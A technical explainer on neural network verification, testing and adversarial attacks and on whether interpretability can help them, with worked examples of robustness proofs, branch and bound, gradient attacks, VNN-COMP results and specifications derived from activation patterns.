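# How interpretability might strengthen verification, testing and adversarial attacks on deep networks

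## What verification, testing, adversarial attack and interpretability each do

A deep neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear rule to the sum to produce its activation. The most common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network that classifies its inputs ends with one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights from examples, so engineers can know every number in a network without being able to predict how it will behave on an untried input.

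Verification is the attempt to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs to look for defects. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an altered input, called an adversarial example, on which the network errs. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Huang, Kroening and colleagues reviewed 202 papers across all four areas in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treated verification and testing as ways to certify a network before deployment, and interpretability as a way to explain its behaviour afterwards. Around 2020, researchers began to propose that knowing what a network has learned would make that network easier to verify, test and attack.

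All of this needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The one that researchers study most is local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input leave its label alone. Write f_k(x) for the score that the network gives label k on input x, and let c be the label with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x with radius e if

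f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other label k and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ e in each coordinate i.

For an image, the coordinates are pixel values and e is the most that any one of them may change. The definition is convenient but rather narrow, because a proof of local robustness for one photograph doesn't establish robustness for another. Goodfellow and Papernot raised two objections to it in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017). First, nobody can list all the inputs x around which the label should stay the same. Second, researchers choose small boxes because people agree that everything inside them deserves the same label, but the true region of constant label is presumably larger and irregular in shape.

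### One example, worked through

Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, a and b, computes the score 3a − 2b, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At (1, 1) the score is 1, so the answer is yes. Now suppose each input can change by up to e.

Verifying local robustness here means finding the lowest score in the box. The score falls when a shrinks and when b grows, so it is lowest at a = 1 − e, b = 1 + e, where it equals 3(1 − e) − 2(1 + e) = 1 − 5e. This is positive whenever e is below 0.2, which proves that the score is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

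At e = 0.3 the property is false, and an attacker can show this by finding the point (0.7, 1.3), which scores 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the classifier once on that point.

A tester who draws points at random from the same box may find no failures. The failing points fill a triangle in one corner that covers about 5.8% of the area, so ten random draws miss it more often than not. At e = 0.21, the triangle shrinks to roughly 1/850 of the area. Goodfellow and Papernot make the general point that testing gives a lower bound on the number of failures, while security requires a guaranteed upper bound.

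A verifier, the program that attempts such proofs, is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof whenever the property holds. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so an "unknown" could mean either that the network violates the property or that the method was too imprecise to prove it. Huang and colleagues also count weaker guarantees as verification, including a bound on some quantity instead of a yes or no, and a statistical claim with a stated margin of error.

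### How verifiers bound a ReLU network

The algebra above was easy because the score was linear. ReLU neurons put kinks in the function, and a slightly larger example shows what verifiers do about them. Let d = a − b, and let the score be

y = 0.25 − ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 0.2).

At (1, 1) the score is 0.25. If each input may move by 0.2, d can range from −0.4 to 0.4. The true minimum of y over the box is 0.05, so the label is safe, and the verifier has to prove that it is.

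Interval bounds, the method that needs the least compute, track only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. The first neuron lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second is at least 0, so y ≥ 0.25 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.15, which is too low to prove the property. The method ignores that both neurons depend on the same d, so when the first reaches 0.4, the second is at 0.2, not 0.

Linear bounds keep some of that dependence by bounding each neuron's output above and below with straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(d) is at most 0.5d + 0.2, and ReLU(d − 0.2) is at least k(d − 0.2) for any slope k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, the terms in d cancel, leaving y ≥ −0.05. This bound is tighter but still not a proof, and no other k gives a better one.

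Case splitting completes the proof. If d is at least 0, the first neuron is exactly d, and with k = 1 the bound becomes 0.25 − d + d − 0.2 = 0.05. If d is at most 0, the first neuron is 0 and y is at least 0.25. These two cases cover the box, and the score is positive in both. Splitting and bounding again is known as branch and bound. The number of cases can double with every neuron split, so verifiers don't split neurons whose sign the bounds already fix, and they stop splitting a case once they have proved it. Even so, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all instances efficiently.

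The leading tools refine this recipe. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best performers use GPUs to propagate linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, much as k was tuned above.

### How attackers search and what testers count

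Most attacks use the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. In the linear example the gradient is (3, −2), so an attacker who wants a lower score decreases a and increases b as far as the box allows. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step and reaches (0.7, 1.3), the lowest-scoring point in the box. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving any point that has left the box back inside.

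Such a search can stall. Replacing 0.25 with 0.15 in the two-neuron network makes the network fail for every d from 0.2 upwards, with a score of −0.05. But the gradient is zero wherever d is negative, so an attack that starts there never moves. Attackers therefore restart from many random points. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers ran PGD for 100 steps from 1,000 starting points per image to remove images on which the attack found failures. The stronger an attack is, the more evidence its failure gives of robustness. Goodfellow and Papernot warned that a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may fail under a search that uses more computation.

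Unlike attackers, who can stop once they reach their one target, testers have to decide when they have tried enough. For this they borrow the coverage criterion from software engineering, where it might count the lines of code that a set of tests has executed. For a network, a coverage criterion measures how much of the internal behaviour the tests have exercised. The simplest, neuron coverage, counts the neurons that at least one test has activated, and has been much criticised. Testers hope that undetected bugs lie in the untested internal behaviour, but full coverage can still miss a failure. If we treat the score in the linear example as a single ReLU neuron, the one test (1, 1) activates it and gives full coverage without revealing the failure at (0.7, 1.3).

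### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, is the best public measure of scale. Each problem has a network, a specification and a time limit. The competition has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks.

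The largest network in the 2026 results is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants that training sets). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties posed for it, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed every pixel to change, so this doesn't show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. Architecture matters at least as much as size. The same competition included two vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in modern language models and have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in 123 of 200 cases, with each pixel allowed to move by 1/255 of its range. The benchmark excluded images that a simple verifier could prove robust, so this result understates the success rate on ordinary images, but it is still low for networks this small.

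The radius also affects how much a verifier can prove, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and robust at a radius of 2/255. The corresponding network for a radius of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove 35.5% both correct and robust at that radius.

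SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, with no case splitting. On the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, against 1,982. This suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in the proofs, though the comparison of methods is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Text is even harder to verify because the number of possible inputs multiplies with every added token (a word or fragment of a word). With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input, which is infeasible at even modest lengths. VNN-COMP has a text benchmark, safeNLP, but its networks have about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers that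 a separate language model has computed from each sentence. A proof on this benchmark covers the small classifier but not the language model.

Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, which stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed all 200 proofs. No tool refuted any of them, but the designers had already discarded most images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark was poorly suited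 to catching false claims. Other benchmarks include hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### The vocabulary of interpretability

Interpretability researchers work with much larger networks than these because they accept weaker evidence than a proof. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from early pictures of what image filters respond to, through attempts to read linguistic properties from activations, to tools that by mid-2024 could extract features from language models with billions of parameters.

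An attribution measures how much each part of an input, or each neuron, contributed to an output. In the linear example, the natural attribution at (1, 1) is 3 for a and −2 for b. These add up to the score of 1 because a linear function is the sum of its inputs' contributions. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so different attribution methods can divide the credit differently.

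A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". One might hope to find one neuron per feature, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features as directions: particular combinations of activations across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train to find such directions. It rewrites a layer's activations h as

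h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where b is a constant, each v is a learned direction and each f is the strength of one feature. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few of the strengths differ from zero on any given input. A transcoder has a similar form and a different target. It takes what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out, so that its sparse features stand in for the layer's computation, where an SAE only redescribes the activations at one place.

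A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit in language models includes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

All these explanations leave something out. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network's computation. Researchers can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the network still shows the behaviour, or test an SAE by feeding its reconstruction back into the network and measuring how far performance drops. Both tests use only a sample of inputs, so an explanation can pass them and still be badly wrong on other inputs.

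Suppose somebody has only ever varied a in the linear classifier, and explains its score as 3a − 2. The explanation is exact wherever b equals 1, including at (1, 1). An attacker who relies on it will change only a, reach (0.7, 1) at e = 0.3, find a score of 0.1 and give up. The attacker has missed a real failure but has asserted nothing false, and would have confirmed any failure found this way by running the classifier. The explanation is a hint when it is used like this, to guide a search whose result something else checks. A verifier that used 3a − 2 in place of the real score would compute a minimum of 1 − 3e, which is 0.1 at e = 0.3, and would wrongly declare the box safe. In that case the explanation is a premise, because the conclusion depends on its truth and no later step catches the mistake.

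In 2016, Xiaowei Huang and three colleagues published a verifier that could handle networks as large as ImageNet classifiers. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, it reached that scale partly by assuming that only some of the hidden neurons matter for each input. It could therefore miss an adversarial example that worked through one of the neglected neurons.

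## Why understanding a network should help, and where the argument can fail

That verifier relied on a guess about which neurons matter. If interpretability could show which ones do, verification might be just as fast without the risk of guessing wrong. Huang and colleagues made a broader argument in the 2020 revision of their survey, in one paragraph near the end of a list of future challenges. They wrote that the key difficulty in verifying, testing or attacking deep networks, apart from their size, is that they are black boxes, so they expected results from interpretability to help.

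They thought interpretability might supply some of the specifications that verifiers lack because engineers train a network on examples instead of writing down what it should do. It might also suggest better ways to generate tests and better things for testers to count than neurons, since a single neuron rarely determines which path an input takes through the network. Attackers had already begun using interpretability. Two published attacks ranked the dimensions of the input (for an image, its pixels) and used the ranking to decide what to alter. Their paragraph doesn't mention faster proofs, a hope that comes from later work on compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that work promising in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025).

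Huang and colleagues called their expectation reasonable and didn't argue for it further. Spelled out, the argument needs four claims:

1. Opacity is part of what makes networks hard to verify, test and attack.
2. Interpretability yields true statements about a network's computation.
3. Verifiers, testers or attackers can use those statements.
4. What they gain exceeds the cost of finding and checking the statements.

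### Full access does not make verification easy

Verifiers and gradient attacks already read every weight, so the network is hardly a black box to them. Verifiers were built partly because networks are opaque to people. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that people can't reason by hand about large networks because they can't understand the structure, so they need a program to do it. Such a program works whether or not anybody understands the network.

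Yet exact verification is hard even with every weight in view. Katz and colleagues argued this by encoding 3SAT, a classic hard problem, as a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which gives three conditions, such as "u is true" or "v is false", and requires at least one to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. 3SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

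A construction in Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) is simple enough to follow by hand. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each clause, let p, q and r be the values of its three conditions, where "u is true" has the value u and "v is false" has the value 1 − v. The clause adds to the output

(2/3)·[ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(q − 1/2) + ReLU(r − 1/2)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3).

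Suppose every input is 0 or 1. If t ≥ 1 of the three conditions hold, the first part is t/3 and the second is (t − 1)/3, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 1/3. If none holds, both parts are 0. The output is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian also proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum. So if a verifier proves that the output for a formula with m clauses always stays below m/3, it has also proved that no assignment satisfies the formula.

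We know what every neuron in this network is for, but the verifier still has to solve 3SAT. Interpretability can't remove this kind of difficulty, because in the worst case verification is just as hard even with a complete and correct explanation of the network.

Soltanalian proves that the hardness of verification doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every starting network. But Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard, and some have been much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, proved several properties of networks for an airborne collision avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Those networks have 300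 ReLU neurons each, so splitting on every neuron could have produced 2^300 cases, but Reluplex could ignore many of the neurons during its search.

The repaired proof by Sälzer and Lange helps locate the difficulty. Once we fix which ReLU neurons are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can answer the question quickly. The slow part is searching through the combinations of active and inactive neurons, so an explanation could help a verifier by ruling out many combinations at once.

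### A relation that bounds miss

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is 0 for every x, but for x between −1 and 1, interval bounds only show that it lies in [−2, 2]. Interval bounds treat the three terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 1, the second between −1 and 0, and the third between −1 and 1, and adding these ranges gives [−2, 2]. The function is 0 because the first two terms always add up to x, which the third term cancels. For positive x they are x and 0, and for negative x they are 0 and x. The same kind of cancellation occurs in the running example used by Katz and colleagues, a two-neuron network whose output always equals its input.

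Both answers come from the same weights. The better one also uses a relation between two neurons, which interval bounds discard.

Knowing the relation helps stronger verifiers less. Linear bounds narrow the range to [−0.5, 0.5], and one split on the sign of x gives exactly 0. The relation starts to matter when there are many such pairs. For example, to prove that the sum of twenty copies of f, each with its own input, stays below 1, a branch-and-bound search using linear bounds has to split at least 19 of the 20 inputs along every path, because each unsplit copy can contribute up to 0.5. That makes at least 2^19 (524,288) cases. Someone who knows the relation can prove it once, in two cases, and apply it to all twenty copies.

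The example overstates the case for interpretability, since the copies are independent and a verifier could bound each one separately. Tools can also look for useful relations without human insight. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds with cutting planes, extra inequalities that can tie several neurons together. Still, a program that has all of a network's weights can fail to use a fact that follows from them.

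### Explanations that are false

If one weight is changed, the function becomes ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(−x) − x. If a researcher tests the claim "this is always 0" only on positive inputs, it passes every test, but at x = −1 the function is 0.1. The usual tests of faithfulness on larger networks can also miss errors on inputs they don't include.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite three other studies as evidence that a plausible explanation may be incomplete or match nothing inside the model.

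Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that researchers can falsify an explanation but never prove it true. If so, a verifier could not rely on explanations, because it needs to know that a statement holds on every input in the region. But this position seems too pessimistic for trained networks. Unlike most of what scientists study, a trained network is a formula that we have in full, and some statements about it can be proved, such as the relation between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The explanations people most want are far larger than that one, however, and proving that they hold throughout a region is a research problem of its own.

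### Statements in a form that a verifier can use

A verifier takes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, both stated mathematically. This is manageable for ACAS Xu because its five inputs are physical quantities. One property is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues express "directly ahead and approaching" as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and limits on the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds.

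A finding such as "this direction in the activations responds to pedestrians" is harder to translate, because nobody knows how to write a condition on pixels that holds exactly when a photograph shows a pedestrian. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so people who write specifications fall back on small regions around the training examples.

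A researcher could instead define "pedestrian" by the network's own feature and require the car to brake whenever that feature is active. VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifications, had no way to refer to hidden neurons when Cordeiro and colleagues wrote. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, lets one specification refer to several networks, so a researcher can at least state in the standard language that a network must agree with a simpler model of it.

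Attackers and testers can use much vaguer statements. An attacker who suspects that a classifier relies too much on background texture can change the background pixels first, then run the network to quickly check whether the suspicion was right.

### What an explanation costs

Even a true and usable explanation may not be worth having. In the earlier two-neuron network with the constant 0.15, a gradient attack stalls if it starts where d, the difference between the inputs, is negative. Someone who understands the formula can go straight to a failure. But half of all random starting points have a positive d, and a gradient attack succeeds from any of them. An attack with ten random restarts misses the failure only about once in a thousand attempts, so understanding the formula adds very little.

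Verification has more to gain, because without an understanding of the network it may require checking exponentially many cases. But complexity theory limits this gain too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that finding a counterexample is NP-hard and confirming that none exists is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. If every true property of every network had a short explanation from which a program could quickly confirm it, those explanations would be certificates for the yes-answers, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this. If they are right, some true properties have no such explanation, however good interpretability becomes.

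For the networks that people actually train, whether understanding helps is an empirical question, and the fair comparison is with the best automatic tool. VNN-COMP allows at most six hours of running time for a whole benchmark. A researcher who spends weeks on an explanation needs a result that justifies the extra time. It could be a proof of a property that no tool can prove in any reasonable time, or an explanation that can be reused for hundreds of properties of the same network.

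### Hints and premises

How accurate an explanation must be depends on how it is used. An explanation used as a hint only has to help often enough to justify the effort it takes, but one used as a premise has to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss usefulness on a practical task as one test of an explanation. That test is sufficient for a hint but not for a premise, which can be useful on many tasks and still be false on the input that matters.

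An attack is the simplest result to check, by running the network on the altered input, but even this takes some care. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the limits of the specification by a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and the organisers would have to count both as correct. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within the region and re-ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer didn't count against a rival's proof.

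Checking a proof requires a record of the reasoning. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified a verifier called Marabou to produce one. In their worked example the network is

y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(a − b)),

with a between 2 and 3 and b between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that y can't lie between 0.25 and 0.5. There are three cases:

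- If the inner neuron is inactive, a − b is at most 0. But a − b is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the inner neuron is active and the outer one is inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both neurons are active, −2(a − b) is at least 0. But it is at most −2.

Each case ends with two bounds that contradict each other, and the verifier records which equations to combine, and in what proportions, to reach the contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and redo the arithmetic. On ACAS Xu, producing these records added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding the original proof.

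An explanation can guide a proof of this kind without making it unsound. A researcher might suggest which neurons to split first, or propose ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x as an intermediate step. If the network actually multiplies ReLU(−x) by 0.9 before subtracting it, the step fails for negative x and the checker will reject the proof, so the researcher loses some time but certifies nothing false.

Proof checking takes extra computation, and the results of most verifiers in the competition must still be taken on trust. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the proofs as extremely large. Their best method shrinks them by 37% to 82% but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The checker may also have bugs, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents one with a formally proved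 core, and reports a trade-off between scalability and reliability. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that a verifier may reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, a gap that no checker of this sort closes.

A proof checker can confirm that a network meets its specification, but nothing comparable checks that the specification describes the right behavior. This is already a problem when people write specifications themselves. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, stating local robustness for one small image takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and the version they examined had no formally defined meaning against which to check those lines. The properties for ACAS Xu at least came from the engineers who designed the system, rather than from the network.

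A specification derived from the network isn't independent of it. Suppose a collision avoidance network has wrongly learned to treat every slow intruder as harmless. A faithful explanation would yield the rule "if the intruder is slow, advise clear of conflict". A verifier would then prove that the network obeys the rule, and any checker would accept the proof. Only somebody who knows about aircraft would see the problem. Interpretability offers only an accurate account of the network, which isn't enough to write a correct specification.

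Coverage scores have a different weakness. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds 1,000 features in a network but misses the one responsible for a failure. A set of tests that activates all 1,000 gets a full score, and running the network on those tests won't reveal the omission. Researchers can evaluate a coverage criterion by checking, across many test sets, whether higher scores go with finding more faults, but they can't learn from this whether a particular score leaves out something important.

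The same explanation can also start as a hint and become a premise. Suppose an attacker uses it as a hint about which pixels to change, and finds no failure. If the network's developer then cites the failed attack as evidence of robustness, that conclusion depends on the explanation having directed the search to the right pixels, and there is no failing input that someone could run to check it.

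## Deriving specifications from what a network has learned

Researchers have no way to write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so they mostly prove local robustness around single photographs. To measure how much these proofs cover, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, compared images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Even the closest pair differed in at least one pixel by clearly more than 0.05 of the brightness range, the largest radius in the 2021 VNN-COMP benchmarks. So a verifier could prove robustness around every training image without covering a single test image. A larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because adversarial examples often lie closer to a training image than new images do.

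One solution is to state the condition on the network's hidden neurons instead of on the input pixels. A person can name a property and look for it in the activations, or start from the activations and work out which properties they guarantee.

### A learned detector for the missing condition

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is easy to specify because the output is a few numbers. To specify "the road bends to the right", people label a set of images, and engineers train a small classifier to predict those labels from the activations of a layer near the output. Cheng and colleagues call this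 classifier an input property characterizer.

The verifier can then ignore everything before that layer. It searches for activations that make the characterizer output "right bend" and the remaining layers steer far left. Every image produces some activations at that layer, so if the verifier proves that no activations have both effects, then no image does either.

The search includes activations that no camera image would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's range over the training images and restricted the search to those ranges. This assumes that new images also keep each neuron within its range, so a monitor checks the neurons while the car is driving and raises a warning if one leaves its range.

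Suppose, for example, that the layer has two neurons, u and v, that the car steers left by u − v, and that the characterizer reports a right bend when v is at least 0.6. If u never exceeded 0.8 in training, then on a reported right bend the car steers left by at most 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This rules out a sharp left turn but not going straight, because u = v = 0.7 is within the recorded ranges. The proof doesn't cover an image that pushes u to 1.3, so such an image would set off the monitor.

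Cheng and colleagues got similar results for Audi's network. They proved that it never suggests steering far left on a right bend, provided the monitor raises no warning. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight there, and suspect that the network itself is at fault. All their data came from one segment of a German motorway. They don't report the network's size or the share of new images that stay within the recorded ranges, so it is hard to know how much driving the proof covers.

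For some properties, they couldn't build a useful characterizer. Their classifier for detecting traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't depend on. If so, a pedestrian characterizer would fail on a network that ignored pedestrians altogether, which is the network we would most want to catch.

### Conditions found in the activations

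*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) derives specifications from the network itself. They have the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output is c", where a ReLU neuron is on when its activation is positive.

In their running example, the first layer computes p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second computes ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q) and ReLU(−0.5p + 0.1q), and the network outputs class 1 when the first of these is larger. If p is on and q is off, the two values are 0.5p and 0, so this pattern guarantees class 1 for every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. These inputs form an unbounded wedge, which no finite box around a single input could cover.

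Gopinath and colleagues found such patterns in two ways. The first starts with the state of every neuron on a single input, then drops neurons from the pattern as long as Reluplex can still prove the property. The second, which needs far fewer calls to Reluplex, trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from which neurons in one layer are on, then uses Reluplex to check each branch as a candidate pattern.

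On one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, a pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs (28%), and the network advised "clear of conflict" on all of them. But the researchers could complete the proof only after strengthening the pattern, and they don't report how many inputs the stronger version covers. In one of their proofs, they had to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

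Coverage was also uneven on MNIST, where the network had only 100 neurons. Of the 22 patterns built up from the first layer, eleven cover fewer than 20 images each, while the broadest covers 3,904. Patterns confined to a later layer seem to cover more, but some of those counts are hard to believe. One pattern that guarantees the answer "0" is listed as covering 19,962 images, but the training set contains only about 6,000 zeros.

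### One pattern for each class

Geng and colleagues looked for a single pattern per class, across all layers. The pattern for the digit 1 includes every neuron that is on for at least a share δ of the training images of 1, or off for at least that share. With δ = 1, it includes only neurons that are always on or always off for those images. Lowering δ adds neurons, so the pattern becomes more specific and fewer images follow it.

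At δ = 1, the pattern for 1 fits 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, but it is too loose to guarantee the label. At δ = 0.99, it fits 959 of them, or 84%, and the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input that fits the pattern as a 1. This result is much broader than any proof of local robustness because it covers the whole input space, including hundreds of images the network had never seen.

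The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although the abstract gives it as a figure for MNIST. The counts for all ten digits add up to 7,815 of 10,000 test images that follow their own digit's pattern at δ = 0.99. For the other digits, Geng and colleagues report a different kind of proof, covering the whole input space, that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

They also combined patterns with ordinary robustness boxes. Of seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples nearby, Marabou proved six robust at a radius of 0.3 when it considered only inputs that follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 2,568 ReLU neurons and δ = 0.9, it proved three of seven such images robust at a radius of 0.12, each against one chosen wrong label.

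The proofs succeed because the adversarial examples don't follow the pattern, so the specification no longer includes them, but the network still gets them wrong. To benefit, a deployed system would have to reject every input that doesn't follow the pattern, including 16% of genuine 1s. The share of genuine images rejected rises quickly as δ falls. At δ = 0.9, only 778 of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow their digit's pattern.

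A pattern that constrains fewer neurons covers more inputs, so *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) searches for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the label. Its exact method calls a verifier for each candidate, which is too slow for large networks. A faster method estimates the minimal pattern, but current verifiers can't feasibly prove that the estimated patterns guarantee the label on large networks.

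### Specifications written in words

A list of neurons that are on or off is hard for a person to interpret. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces Conspec, a language for stating properties such as "if the network classifies an image as a truck, the image shows wheels more strongly than wings".

Mangal and colleagues measured how strongly an image shows wheels using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" serves as the direction for "metallic". The network under test was ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes such as truck, car and plane. It encodes an image as a vector w of 512 numbers, and a single linear layer uses w to pick the label. They fitted a linear map, z = Mw + d,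 from ResNet18's vectors to CLIP's.

The check is then simple. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 in the directions of "wheels" and "wings". Cosine similarity, CLIP's measure of closeness, divides both z·a and z·b by the length of z, so the length cancels, and wheels beat wings exactly when

(Mw + d)·(a − b) > 0.

Both this and the condition that ResNet18 outputs "truck" are linear in w, so a solver can search for a counterexample in a few seconds without analyzing the layers that compute w from pixels.

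The solver also needs a region to search. Mangal and colleagues drew boxes around the vectors of images that ResNet18 had labelled as trucks or cars. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. The three boxes that satisfied every property they checked each contained only a single point. Many of the failures may be artefacts, since a box also contains vectors that no real image produces. Mangal and colleagues don't report what share of images falls in regions where a property holds.

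They suggested checking the properties on each image at run time instead, which does not require a region. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) applies vision-language models to this kind of analysis and names Conspec among its closest predecessors.

### Does the specification say what the network should do?

The circularity objection is that a specification derived from a network can reproduce the network's mistakes, and it applies to one of Gopinath and colleagues' own examples. They took a handwritten 1 that their MNIST network had misread as a 2, extracted its activation pattern, and computed a box of similar images that the network also labels 2. The box is useful for debugging because it supplies related mistakes, but using it as a specification would treat the wrong label as correct.

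Geng and colleagues are less exposed to this objection, because they build each pattern from images that people have labelled. But no person has looked at all the other inputs that follow the pattern. They suggest that their verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but they also show a test image that follows the pattern and is labelled 7. Across all ten digits, 24 test images follow the δ = 0.99 pattern of a digit other than their own. Geng and colleagues blame the data, since such images look ambiguous to people too. They may well be right, but the proof doesn't help decide this, so a person has to look at each image.

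People can review a specification before anyone relies on it, and this worked for ACAS Xu. One inferred property was that the network advises "clear of conflict", whatever the two speeds are, when an intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the aircraft and heading in almost the opposite direction. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid, though they hadn't known about it. They could judge it from their knowledge of aircraft because its terms are physical quantities.

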